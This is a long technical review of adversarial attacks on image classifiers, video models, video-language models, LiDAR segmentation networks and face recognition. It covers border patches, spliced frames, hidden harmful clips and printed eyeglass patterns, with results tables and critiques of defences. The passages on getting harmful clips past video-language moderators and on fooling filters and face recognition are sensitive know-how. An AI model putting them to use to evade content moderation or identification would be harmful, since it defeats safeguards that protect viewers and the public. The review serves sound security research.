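Cropping is the more obvious defence, but the paper doesn't test it. If a picture has a four-pixel border, cutting four pixels from each side removes the attack and restores the original. No defence against a patch can restore the original, because the patch has replaced the pixels under it.

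The same crop also removes 7% of the pixels from a 224 by 224 upload that has no adversarial border, and the site must guess how much to crop. To be safe against a 20-pixel border, it would have to discard about a third of every picture that size, and viewers who badly want the video may well put up with a wide border. A site could look for a border first and crop only when it finds one, but the attacker could then try to fool the border detector too.

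*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) proposed a gentler form of cropping against faint noise, averaging the classifier's predictions over random crops. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) got past this defense by applying EOT directly. That result carries over to borders only if some crops keep part of the border, because otherwise the attacker has nothing to optimize.

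A border can also help the defender. *TTP* (2025) adds padding around a picture and compares the model's internal description of the picture before and after. This description changes much more for attacked pictures than for clean ones, so TTP can flag the attacked ones and then adjust the padding to move the model's output back towards the right answer.

### Borders without access to the model

Croce and colleagues applied their random search to borders as well as patches, this time making a separate border for each picture. The border replaces the outermost pixels, so the picture stays the same size but loses a little of its edge. At each step, the program picks a random border pixel as the corner of a square and paints one random colour wherever the square overlaps the border. When the squares had to fit entirely within the border, the success rate against the ResNet fell from 94.0% to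 80.7%.

| Goal | Border width | Query limit | Success, VGG / ResNet | Median queries, VGG / ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 2 pixels | 10,000 | 90.2% / 94.0% | 763 / 588 |
| A chosen label | 3 pixels | 50,000 | 65.7% / 88.0% | 27,590 / 15,325 |

A gradient-based attack succeeded every time in all four settings. The ResNet was harder to fool than the other network with a patch but easier with a border, so a network's resistance to one shape is a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

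Poor transfer between models is a problem for the upload scenario. Żołna and colleagues defend their use of the model's internals on the grounds that an attacker can build the pattern on a substitute model. Croce and colleagues tried this with universal borders aimed at a chosen label. The borders worked on over 99% of new pictures on the network they were built on, but on 0.0% when moved between the VGG and the ResNet in either direction. However, an uploader only needs a label that the filter allows, and neither paper measures how well borders transfer when any wrong label will do.

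### Whole frames added to a video

The earliest of these video attacks needed no optimized pattern. In *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) tested Google's Cloud Video Intelligence, a service that labelled the contents of videos. They made a one-minute video showing only a building. When they replaced the first frame of every second with a picture of a car, the service returned only labels about cars, but when they replaced the second frame instead, it returned only labels about buildings. As of April 2017, the service evidently analyzed only the first frame of each second.

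With that knowledge, they made the service label an animal video "Audi" with 98% confidence by replacing one frame in 25 with a picture of a car. Blending the picture into the existing frame at a quarter strength also worked. They proposed sampling frames at random, so that an attacker who controls one frame in 25 supplies only 4% of what the model receives. They approximated this defense by inserting the pictures at random positions, two per second, and the labels stayed mostly the same as for the original video.

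Chen and colleagues attack the classifier itself. They take a video, add dummy frames such as a black card with "thanks for watching", and look for noise $E$ on those frames alone that minimizes

$$\lambda \|E\|_\infty - \ell\big(y,\, J(\hat X)\big)$$

Here $\hat X$ is the lengthened video, $J(\hat X)$ is the model's output, and the loss $\ell$ grows as that output moves away from the correct label $y$. The first term keeps the noise faint, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight this has relative to fooling the model.

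The paper is inconsistent about how much of the video the attacker controls. The 2019 version starts with 24 frames, adds two adversarial ones, and then appends "another 2 frames from the original video" to reach 28. This most naturally means 24 + 2 + 2, so the attacker controls 7% of the frames. But in the supplement to the version published in 2021, Chen and colleagues give each original video 28 frames, and the published abstract describes some frames as "replaced by dummy contents". If the adversarial frames replace original ones, the original video is not fully intact.

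The experiment covered six video models on UCF101 and counted only videos that the attacked model had classified correctly. The table gives percentages. In the last column, the noise came from the other five models.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Success, noise made for each video | Success, one noise pattern for all videos | Success on a model not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D-Inception | 94.9 | 99.5 | 69.3 | 2.0 |
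| ResNet3D | 83.7 | 95.1 | 96.6 | 6.4 |
| P3D | 58.8 | 100 | 98.4 | 59.0 |
| I3D-ResNet | 57.7 | 100 | 98.1 | 39.5 |
| C3D | 50.9 | 97.3 | 98.1 | 20.8 |
| CNN+LSTM | 34.5 | 100 | 47.1 | 77.6 |

With noise made for each video, a baseline that altered the video's own frames did equally well or slightly better, at 97.8 to 100%, but it needed more noise. Its average change per pixel was 0.20 compared with 0.02 on P3D, and 0.24 compared with 0.14 on C3D. These figures leave out the card, which is a huge change when measured in pixels. Chen and colleagues accept this but argue that people don't mind a closing card.

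The advantage is clearer when one noise pattern is used for every video. The baseline fooled P3D 20.7% of the time and I3D-Inception 2.6% of the time, although the added frames often carried more noise than the baseline's. Chen and colleagues think the shared card makes all the videos more alike to the model, so a single noise pattern can fool it on many of them. This explanation fits these results but not all of those on HMDB-51, a second set of action clips. There, the universal noise fooled I3D-Inception only 2.3% of the time and did worse than the baseline on CNN+LSTM.

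The results don't support the claim of strong transfer well. On UCF101, noise built on the other five models almost never fooled either of the two most accurate models, and the least accurate model was fooled most often. Low accuracy can't fully explain when the noise transfers, because on HMDB-51 all six models were over 91% accurate and P3D was still fooled in 93.5% of cases. But on that dataset I3D-Inception was never fooled, and C3D was fooled in only 4% of cases.

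The card's position makes little difference. Success stayed between 94.2% and 100% at six positions from the start of the clip to the end, so trimming the ending would not reliably stop the attack. A site could look for frames that don't fit their neighbours. *AdvIT* (2019), which checks for consistency over time, detected almost all the attacked frames in its own tests on segmentation, human poses and object detection. But an ordinary closing card doesn't fit its neighbours either, so this kind of detector might flag a great many harmless videos. Chen and colleagues also tried adding a term that pulls the model's internal description of the card towards that of normal frames. This worked, but it gradually reduced the attack's success.

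### Attacks on the video's own frames

Other attacks alter existing frames, usually too slightly for anyone to notice. Their results help explain why two added frames can be enough. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (2018) penalized the sum of the L2 norms of the noise in each frame, which favours concentrating the noise in a few frames. The model processed the frames in order and carried information forward, so noise in early frames disrupted how it processed later frames that had hardly changed.

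That mechanism is specific to one type of model, but newer types can also be fooled through a single frame. *Just One Moment* (2020) found the most vulnerable frame in each of three action-recognition networks and attacked only that one. Changes of up to 4 brightness steps fooled the networks 79 to 95% of the time, and changes of up to 16 steps did so 97 to 100% of the time. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) also attacked a single frame and fooled I3D at least 99.5% of the time. A classifier that gives one frame so much weight has little protection against an attacker who can add a frame to the video.

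Two attacks are easy to see. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) makes a video flicker by shifting the colour of each whole frame by a different amount. One version works on many videos without being synchronized with them, which makes it usable in a real scene but also visible. A drawback, according to *Just One Moment*, is that people notice changes over time more readily than changes in space. The flickering paper argues, in effect, that visibility may not matter, because some systems have no human observer and a viewer who sees a flicker may not suspect an attack. *LogoStyleFool* (2023) puts a restyled logo in a corner of the video, where viewers are used to seeing one.

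### Video-language models

A video-language model answers questions about a video. It typically picks 8 to 32 frames, compresses each into a small number of tokens and passes these to a language model. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) showed on five models that an attacker can exploit each of these steps without an optimized pattern. They hid violent, criminal or pornographic clips inside harmless videos by splicing in a four-second clip, playing it in a corner at a fifth of the frame's width and height, or blending it over the whole picture at half strength. In most combinations of model and method, the model failed to mention more than 90% of the clips, though anyone watching could see them.

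Cao and colleagues attribute the omission of spliced clips partly to sampling. A model that takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video samples about one every eight seconds, so a four-second clip can fall between frames. But a clip of that length placed at random would still be sampled about half the time, so sampling alone would not produce omission rates above 90%. They also point to compression, which blurs small regions, and to the language model giving too little weight to what the vision part has found. To support the second of these, they showed that the vision part of one model recognized many more of the harmful videos by itself than the complete model did.

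*FeatureFool* (2025) dismisses spliced clips as easy for a person to notice and filter out. That is true if the person watches the video, but Cao and colleagues are worried about people who skim it and trust the summary.

Resizing and similar treatments help little here. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, tried eleven defences on five models, including random resizing and padding, and used only videos whose harmful content the undefended model had missed. In most of the 825 combinations, the defence recovered fewer than 10% of the videos, and often none. Random resizing and padding recovered at most 8% of the corner clips. The best result for corner clips was 42%, which a patch-removal method achieved on pornographic clips with a single model. These defences are designed to disrupt a delicate pattern that breaks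 when the picture changes, but an ordinary clip contains no such pattern. They also cannot restore a frame that the model never sampled. The choice of model explained 25.4% of the variation in results, and the choice of defence explained 3.1%.

Optimized patterns work on these models too. In *VidDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) used full access to the model to train one corner patch that lengthens its answers when repeated in every frame. On driving videos, LLaVA-NeXT-Video's average answer grew from 28 tokens to 334, and the delay from 1.1 seconds to 9.4. Two earlier faint-noise attacks, adapted from still images, barely lengthened the answers, and Tang and colleagues conclude that frame sampling and pooling dilute such noise. Faint changes can still work, however. In an example from *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026), changes of at most one brightness step made Qwen3-VL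 describe a video of a cat as a cook pouring liquid into a bowl, and deny that it contained a cat.

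## Attacks on the segmentation of recorded 3D scenes

A point cloud is a list of points in no particular order, unlike a photograph, where a model can find a pixel's neighbours in the next row or column of the grid. A segmentation model therefore needs a way to work out which points are close together, and the method it uses affects which attacks succeed.

### How a model turns points into labels

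Some models work on the raw points. PointNet, an early example, runs the same small network on every point and then takes the maximum of each feature over the whole cloud, so the order of the points doesn't matter. PointNet captures little local shape, so its successor, PointNet++, repeats the procedure on small groups of nearby points, then on groups of those groups. ResGCN-28 links each point to 16 neighbours and passes information along the links. RandLA-Net discards points at random so that it can process very large clouds.

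Voxel models such as MinkUNet divide space into small cells and process the occupied ones much as an image network processes pixels. Cylinder3D arranges its cells in a cylinder around the sensor, PolarNet converts its cells into a view from above, and SPVCNN runs a voxel branch and a point branch side by side.

Other models use a range image, a LiDAR scan unrolled into a 2D picture. For a point at $(x, y, z)$, with the scanner at the origin, the program calculates

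$$r=\sqrt{x^2+y^2+z^2},\qquad \theta=\mathrm{atan2}(y,x),\qquad \phi=\arcsin(z/r)$$

The horizontal angle $\theta$ determines the column, the vertical angle $\phi$ determines the row, and the pixel stores the distance $r$. An image network then labels the pixels.

In nearly all of these designs, a point's label depends on the surrounding points, because a single point carries little information. A point one metre above the ground could belong to a car door, a hedge or a pedestrian, and the shape around it is needed to tell which. An attacker can therefore change a point's label by altering nearby points, but an attack on one object can also change labels on a neighbouring object.

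The same dependence also complicates attacks on coordinates. An attacker calculates which way to move each point assuming that the groups stay fixed. Once the points move, the model may sample different neighbours, and the calculation is no longer accurate. Attacks on voxel models have a similar problem, since moving a point can empty one cell and fill another. *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* (2022) develops an attack for networks whose structure changes with the input in this way.

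Small movements of points can disappear in a range image. With 1,024 columns around the full circle, each column is about 12 cm wide at a distance of 20 metres, so a point that moves 3 cm sideways will usually stay in the same pixel, at almost the same distance. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, measured this effect with LENet, a range-image network, on scans of a university campus. An attack on the 3D points lowered the intersection over union by 15.9%, while an attack on the range image lowered it by 30.9%. They don't explain how they matched the sizes of the two attacks, so the exact ratio means little.

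### Colour and coordinates

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared attacks on PointNet++, ResGCN-28 and RandLA-Net, with full access to each model. The indoor dataset, S3DIS, contains scanned rooms with 13 classes, stored in clouds of 4,096 points. The outdoor dataset, Semantic3D, has 8 classes and more than 100 million points per cloud. Both store a colour for every point.

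The attacker has one of two goals. A hiding attack picks an object and tries to give its points the label of something else, such as the wall behind it. A degradation attack tries to make as many labels as possible wrong. For hiding, let $R$ be the changes, $X'$ the altered cloud, $T$ the chosen points and $Y_T$ the labels the attacker wants them to have. The bounded attack solves

$$\min_R\; L_T(X', Y_T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(R)\le\varepsilon$$

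where $D$ measures the size of the change. The unbounded attack drops the limit and makes size one of three things to keep low:

$$\min_R\; D(R)+\lambda_1 L_T(X',Y_T)+\lambda_2 S(X')$$

The penalty $S$ adds up the distances from each point to its ten nearest neighbours, which keeps the cloud smooth. The loss is

$$L_T=\sum_{i\in T}\max\Big(\max_{j\ne y_i} Z_j(x'_i)-Z_{y_i}(x'_i),\;0\Big)$$

where $Z_j$ is the model's score for class $j$ and $y_i$ is the label the attacker wants. If a point on a whiteboard scores 6 for "board" and 2 for "wall", it adds 4 to the loss. Once "wall" takes the lead it adds nothing, and the optimizer can concentrate on other points.

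For degradation, the loss is instead the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, and the attacker tries to reduce it. The formulas in the paper have the opposite sign and would strengthen the correct labels. Given the results, this must be a mistake.

Xu and colleagues first compared attacks on colour with attacks on coordinates. For degradation attacks on ResGCN-28, the table gives the average number of points changed and the accuracy after the attack (the share of points labelled correctly).

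| What the attack changes | Unbounded: points, accuracy | Bounded: points, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,635, 9.0% | 1,130, 12.1% |
| Coordinates | 4,065, 27.6% | 2,994, 16.5% |
| Both | 2,519, 12.6% | 2,407, 31.1% |

Colour was easier to attack than coordinates, which Xu and colleagues attribute to how the model samples neighbouring points. Attacking coordinates changed over 88% of the sampled neighbours, whereas they argue that recolouring a point doesn't affect the sampling. However, the number of points altered by an attack doesn't reflect how far each one moved or how much its colour changed, and in the bounded attack the gap in accuracy is only about four percentage points. They didn't attack coordinates on RandLA-Net, because its random sampling makes the points hard to track.

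The remaining experiments changed only colour. The next table gives average accuracy in percent under degradation attacks. The random noise had the same total size as the unbounded attack.

| Model and dataset | Before | Random noise | Bounded | Unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++, S3DIS | 82.65 | 77.26 | 19.11 | 7.86 |
| ResGCN-28, S3DIS | 85.90 | 82.36 | 42.16 | 6.75 |
| RandLA-Net, S3DIS | 84.25 | 78.01 | 59.60 | 7.45 |
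| RandLA-Net, Semantic3D | 98.25 | 79.30 | not tested | 16.00 |

The 84.25% follows from the drops listed in the paper, although its text gives 87.2%.

Random noise accounted for little of the damage indoors, but outdoors noise alone caused a 19-point drop. The outdoor results also varied widely, with one point cloud still at 90.82% accuracy after the attack and another at 0%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the three models are about equally vulnerable to the unbounded attack. The similar accuracies of 7 or 8% are weak evidence for this, because the attack was set to stop once accuracy fell below 7.6%, the level of random guessing among 13 classes. The unbounded attack's advantage over the bounded one is also hard to interpret, since it was allowed 1,000 steps rather than 50.

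Success at hiding an object depended heavily on what the object was. The unbounded attack relabelled over 90% of the points on windows, doors, bookcases and boards as wall, in all three models. For chairs, the figure was 18% on PointNet++, 52% on ResGCN-28 and 86% on RandLA-Net. Xu and colleagues suspect that complex shapes are harder to relabel. A board is also flat and hangs on a wall, so colour may be the main difference between them, whereas a recoloured chair keeps its shape. Outdoors, the attack relabelled about 95% of the points on cars as vegetation, but only 74% as natural terrain.

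The attacks partly transfer between models. Four hundred adversarial point clouds that reduced one PointNet++ model's accuracy to 7% reduced that of a second, separately trained PointNet++ model to 34%. Clouds made to attack ResGCN-28 reduced PointNet++'s accuracy to 39% after the researchers converted the clouds' values to the range PointNet++ uses.

These results apply to scanners that record colour and to systems that combine a laser scanner with a camera. Many LiDAR models for cars receive only coordinates and reflection strength, so they are harder to attack because there is no colour to alter.

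### Moving, adding and removing LiDAR points

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Mahima, Perera and colleagues, 2023) tested six networks on 500 scans from SemanticKITTI, a set of street scans from a 64-beam LiDAR. One attack moved existing points along the gradient, another added copies of the most influential points and shifted them, and a third deleted the most influential points. The table gives the percentage of its original mIoU that each network kept at the strongest settings: shifts of up to 0.09 (presumably metres), 9% extra points shifted by up to 0.9, and 9% of points removed.

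| Network | Works on | Points moved | Points added | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Points | 60.0 | 40.4 | 60.9 |
| PointNet++ | Points | 47.7 | 80.6 | 72.6 |
| MinkUNet | Voxels | 39.8 | 91.6 | 80.1 |
| Cylinder3D | Voxels | 29.2 | 59.1 | 66.3 |
| PolarNet | Voxels, seen from above | 45.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 |
| SPVCNN | Points and voxels | 44.0 | 89.9 | 78.5 |

Moving points did the most damage to every network except PointNet. The last column overstates the damage from deleting points, because Mahima and colleagues counted every deleted point as an error. That is reasonable if the deleted points made up a car in the road. But when they deleted scattered points and scored only the ones that were left, four of the six networks labelled those about as well as before.

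Mahima and colleagues rank Cylinder3D as the most vulnerable network and attribute SPVCNN's resistance to its use of both points and voxels. The transfer results cast doubt on this ranking. Scans attacked through PointNet reduced SPVCNN to 25.4% of its original mIoU and MinkUNet to 25.1%, while direct attacks on those networks reduced them only to 44.0% and 39.8%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without, so the direct attacks on these two networks must have been weak. One likely reason is that points can cross from one cell to another. Mahima and colleagues conclude that PointNet and PointNet++ make good substitute models for attacks on other networks. Both kept at least 92% of their own mIoU against shifted points made for other networks, which Mahima and colleagues attribute to the way the two networks rescale coordinates.

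Moving points reduced intersection over union most for roads, sidewalks and terrain. These classes are also common, and the drop was measured in absolute terms, so a class that the network labels well can lose more. Mahima and colleagues note that an attacker who wants a car to disappear would probably need a targeted attack.

### Attacks on range images

Mahima and colleagues left out range-image networks, which two groups attacked in 2026. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) presents a test framework that keeps each model in its own software environment. The framework sends scans to the model over a simple web interface and receives predictions or, in white-box tests, gradients. To run the same attack on a new model, a researcher only has to write one short loading function.

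For segmentation, it offers a white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), and a black-box one, Square Attack. PGD takes repeated gradient steps and brings the result back within the perturbation limit after each. Square Attack tries random square changes and keeps those that strengthen the attack. On SemanticKITTI, PGD lowered LENet's mIoU from 64.7% to between 50.1% and 41.7% under three L2 limits, and to between 43.9% and 34.7% under three L-infinity limits. On SemanticPOSS, which contains campus scans, the strongest attacks lowered mIoU from 52.7% to 34.4% and 28.8%. Two other range-image networks, CENet and FIDNet, lost about the same share of their mIoU as LENet, between 27 and 28% at the middle L2 limit.

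With the L-infinity limit at 0.3, PGD left LENet at 38.3% on SemanticKITTI, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left it at 19.5%. These figures contradict the paper's treatment of white-box attacks as an upper bound on the risk. PGD's step size is a likely cause. It took 40 steps, each 1/40 of the limit, so a value could reach the limit only if every step went in the same direction. The PGD figures therefore understate how vulnerable the networks are.

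LiDAR-SHIELD also tests object detectors on real street scans from KITTI and simulated scans from the CARLA driving simulator. When attacks could move points by up to 10 cm, the detector PointPillars kept 10.6% of its mAP on KITTI and 3.5% in CARLA. SECOND, which uses voxels, kept 65.5% on KITTI and 73.2% in CARLA.

Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, don't alter a recorded scan at all. They generate a new one with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The generator receives a map of labels from a real SemanticKITTI scan, with road here and cars there, and produces a range image to match in 50 steps. It works on a compressed version $z$ of the image. During the second half of the process, the program decodes $z$, runs CENet on the result and nudges $z$ in the direction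 that makes CENet's labels worse:

$$z_{t-1}=z'_{t-1}+s\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}$$

Here $z'_{t-1}$ is the ordinary result of the step, $g_t$ is the gradient of the segmentation loss and $s$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Leaving the first half of the steps unadjusted lets the layout of the scene form first. Running all the steps from the same starting noise without adjustments gives a matching clean scan for comparison.

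The table shows the relative drop in mIoU over 1,024 generated scans for CENet and for RangeNet++, which was not used in the guidance. FRID measures the distance from real scans, so lower values mean more realistic scans. FGSM takes a single gradient step, and SegPGD is a version of PGD for segmentation. Both were applied to the finished clean scans.

| Attack | Fall on CENet | Fall on RangeNet++ | FRID |
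|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106.9 |
| Guided diffusion, $s=6$ | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| Guided diffusion, $s=10$ | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| FGSM, limit 0.016 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 109.8 |
| SegPGD, limit 0.004 | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, limit 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |

Bouras and colleagues stress that guided diffusion at $s=6$ transfers better than SegPGD at 0.004. But SegPGD at 0.016 damages both networks more than guided diffusion does at either strength, and its scans are more realistic by the same measure.

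The starting accuracy is also very low. On the clean generated scans, CENet's mIoU was only 9.19% and RangeNet++'s 18.91%, because both networks were trained on real scans. The results for individual classes are more informative. RangeNet++'s intersection over union fell from 68.5% to 31.3% for cars at $s=6$, and from 66.2% to 25.0% for roads. Some of this fall may not be network error, because the nudges change the geometry, and if a generated car no longer looks like a car, a different label is not a mistake. The paper includes no human check that the scans still match their label maps.

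### Which changes could be real, and who would notice

Every attack in this section alters or replaces stored data. The attacker must control the file or the link between the sensor and the model. An attacker with that control could often replay an old scan instead.

A real object can't make most of these changes. A laser pulse normally returns from the first surface it hits, so an object can add points only where it stands, and it hides whatever is behind it. It can't move thousands of separate points by a few centimetres each, or delete a scattered 9% of them. Mahima and colleagues accept that their attacks are not physically realizable. Xu and colleagues suggest that stickers or odd-shaped objects might reproduce their changes, but they did not test this. An added cluster of points is closest to what an object could produce, and other researchers have misled LiDAR models with real cardboard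 and road signs.

None of these studies tested what people could see. If the paper's L2 figure is an ordinary Euclidean distance, the colour changes for ResGCN-28 average about ten of 255 brightness steps per value. Someone looking closely at a plain wall might see faint speckle. Shifts of several centimetres would roughen flat surfaces such as roads, and added points can float in mid-air, which is easy to see from the right angle. Missing points are harder to spot because LiDAR scans already have many gaps. The strongest FGSM and SegPGD attacks cover the range image in fine noise, while guided diffusion leaves it smooth. A viewer might accept a guided scan as genuine on a screen, but not when comparing it with the real street.

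### Filtering, resampling and adversarial training

The first attacks on point clouds, in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018), moved or added points to fool PointNet when it classified single objects. Such points often stood out from the surface, and a simple filter could remove them. Statistical outlier removal calculates each point's average distance $d_i$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours and keeps the point only if

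$$d_i<\mu+\alpha\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the cloud. Liu (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, found simple defences so effective that point cloud networks seemed easier to defend than image classifiers.

*DUP-Net* (2018) combines this filter with a network that adds new points to the cloud. Its inventors expected it to resist further attacks because the filter has no usable gradient. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, tested this on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models in 40 classes. Accuracy with DUP-Net was 84.5% under the original attack, which ignored the defence. When they treated the filter as a fixed mask at each step of the attack, so that the gradient could pass through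 the surviving points, accuracy fell to 0%. This attack needed changes about twice as large, though by their account still almost impossible to see. PGD with no special treatment of the filter cut accuracy to 5.4% at the smallest perturbation limit tested.

There is less evidence on how well defences work for segmentation. Xu and colleagues tested two filters on ResGCN-28 with 100 point clouds. Randomly dropping about 1% of the points raised accuracy from 42% to 46% under the bounded attack and from 7% to 11% under the unbounded one. Outlier removal, extended to use colour as well as position, raised accuracy to 47% and 41% respectively. Neither filter brought accuracy close to the original 86%, even though the attacks were not designed to evade them. Mahima and colleagues tried resampling the points by rounding their coordinates and keeping one point per position, which made little difference.

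Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data. Sun and colleagues found that it helps PointNet less because the network takes the maximum over all points. Replacing that step with a learned one that sorts the features first raised accuracy under attack from 18.5% to 47.0%. More than half of the objects were still mislabeled, and the test covered only small movements of points.

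Gkillas and colleagues (2025) compare adversarial training with a small cleaning network placed in front of LENet. On SemanticKITTI, mIoU was 64.7% on untouched scans. Under the strongest attack, it fell to 41.7% without a defence, 53.1% with adversarial training and 57.5% with the cleaning network. They also ran the cleaning network on a car's onboard computer, using scans from a 20-minute drive. The attack was still digital, and because the drive had no human labels, they scored the results against the model's own predictions on the untouched scans.

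They report no adaptive attack. The cleaning network consists of differentiable layers, so an attacker who knew about it could calculate gradients through both networks, much as Sun and colleagues did with the part of DUP-Net that adds points. Weak testing is common in this field. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) criticizes the testing of defences against only a few early attacks, and *PWAVEP* (2026) notes that outlier removal has become less effective as attacks have improved. *APC* (2026) trains its cleaning module on several kinds of attack and reports that it also works against kinds not used in training. This is a better test than most, but it doesn't show that the module works against attacks designed to defeat it.

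## Printed attacks photographed in the real world

An attacker who cannot reach the stored data may still own a printer, but the pattern then has to survive printing and photography.

### What the pattern loses on the way

When an attacker prints a patch to wear, the first losses come from the printer, which can reproduce only some of the colours that an image file can hold and gets many of those slightly wrong. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) found that printed and scanned patterns differed from the file by an average of 22.9 per pixel. In the paper's tests on image files, changing the face's pixels by an average of only 1.7 was enough to fool a face recognition model. A printing error thirteen times as large would probably erase such a small change.

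The scene then changes the pattern further. Dim light darkens the colours, coloured light shifts them, and glossy paper can reflect a window. A square patch looks half as wide when viewed from 60 degrees to the side. Distance removes fine detail. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and the detector shrinks each picture to 640 pixels across, a patch 24 cm wide spans about 89 pixels at 1.5 metres but only 15 at 9 metres, where each pixel averages about 400 pixels of the original design.

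The camera adds noise, adjusts brightness and colour, and often compresses the picture as a JPEG. A detector also has to find the object before labelling it. Its bounding boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern can appear in a slightly different place within the box each time.

### Designing for the printer

Sharif and colleagues added two penalties to the attacker's objective, and later attacks on road signs and people use them too. The non-printability score is high for colours that the printer can't reproduce. To find out which colours it could, they printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the more than 10,000 colours in the photograph to a set $P$ of 30. The score of a pixel with colour $\hat p$ is the product of its distances to all of these:

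$$\mathrm{NPS}(\hat p)=\prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|$$

A patch's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. If a printer can produce only the greys 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.5 scores 0 because one of its distances is zero. A pixel of 1.0 scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045, and a pixel of 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. The formula is only a rough guide, since 0.7 gets the lower score even though it is twice as far from the nearest printable grey as 1.0 is.

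Total variation penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. For a pattern $r$ it is

$$TV(r)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2+(r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

A chequerboard of 4 by 4 pixels, black (0) and white (1), has a total variation of 18.7 if we ignore neighbours beyond the edge. A square of the same size with its left half black and its right half white has a total variation of only 4. If a distant camera averages each block of 2 by 2 pixels into one, the chequerboard turns plain grey, while the two halves stay black and white.

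Sharif and colleagues also recorded which colour the printer produced for each colour they requested, then requested whichever would print closest to the one they wanted. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, couldn't rely on such measurements because the colours of their 3D prints varied from one print to the next. They treated the colour error as another random variation in EOT, multiplying each colour channel by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and shifting it by up to 0.15. With this method the attacker doesn't need to measure the printer, but they found that a wider range of variations generally requires a larger change, which makes the pattern more visible.

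### Photographs on office paper

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested how well an ordinary digital attack still works after printing and photographing, without any of these corrections. They added faint noise to ImageNet photographs, with the largest allowed change to each pixel value ranging from 2 to 16 brightness steps. They printed altered and unaltered copies side by side on an office printer and photographed the pages with a Nexus 5X phone, indoors and roughly straight on. A program used codes in the corners of each page to straighten and crop the pictures, which the Inception v3 classifier then labeled. Each setting used 102 images. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent at the limit of 16 steps.

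| Attack | Altered, on file | Altered, photographed | Unaltered, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large gradient step | 36.3 | 36.4 | 79.8 |
| Many small steps | 28.4 | 49.0 | 72.9 |
| Many small steps towards the least likely class | 1.0 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

The least-likely-class attack was the strongest on digital files but the weakest once the pictures were printed and photographed. Of the pictures that had fooled the classifier digitally, 72.2% were classified correctly again when photographed, compared with 12.5% for the attack that takes a single large step. Kurakin and colleagues think that repeated small steps produce a delicate pattern that depends on exact pixel values. For the least-likely-class attack, the share rose to 87.5% when they used only pictures on which the digital attack had succeeded with at least 80% confidence. An attacker who tests only on digital files could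 therefore choose a method and pictures that work poorly in print.

They also applied single distortions to 1,000 image files. Changes in brightness and contrast undid less than 5% of the first two attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80 or 90% of the attacks that used many small steps. Fine detail is evidently more fragile than overall brightness, which supports penalizing total variation. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of camera angle, because the program straightened every picture.

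*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test with an iPhone 13 Pro and 113 photographs. This time the ordinary attacks, including the single-step one, failed after printing. Differences between printers may explain the different results. The attacks worked again, often reducing accuracy to zero, when the optimizer calculated the loss from the model's output on the photograph and then updated the image file as if printing had not changed it. Even faint noise can therefore survive printing if the attacker can photograph test prints first.

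### Eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues put a bold pattern on the front of a pair of eyeglasses, which covered about 6% of the face picture. They attacked one network that recognized 10 people and another that recognized 143. Three of the researchers were among the people both networks could recognize, and they wore the glasses themselves.

The program drew the frames onto photographs of the wearer without glasses. At each step it moved the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, looking for one pattern that worked on all the photographs. The researchers printed the pattern on glossy paper, which cost about 22 cents per print, and fixed it to real frames. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from a Canon camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs.

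Attacks of this kind on the two networks succeeded every time on image files, both at avoiding recognition and at impersonating a randomly chosen person. The table shows the percentage of photographs in which the worn glasses succeeded. In the last column, the network accepted a match only if its confidence was above 0.85 or 0.90, thresholds the researchers chose to keep false matches rare.

| Network | Wearer | Avoiding recognition | Impersonation | Impersonation, high confidence |
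|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100 | 87.9 | 48.5 |
| | B | 97.2 | 88.0 | 75.0 |
| | C | 80.0 | 16.1 | 0 |
| 143 people | A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | B | 100 | 16.2 | 0 |
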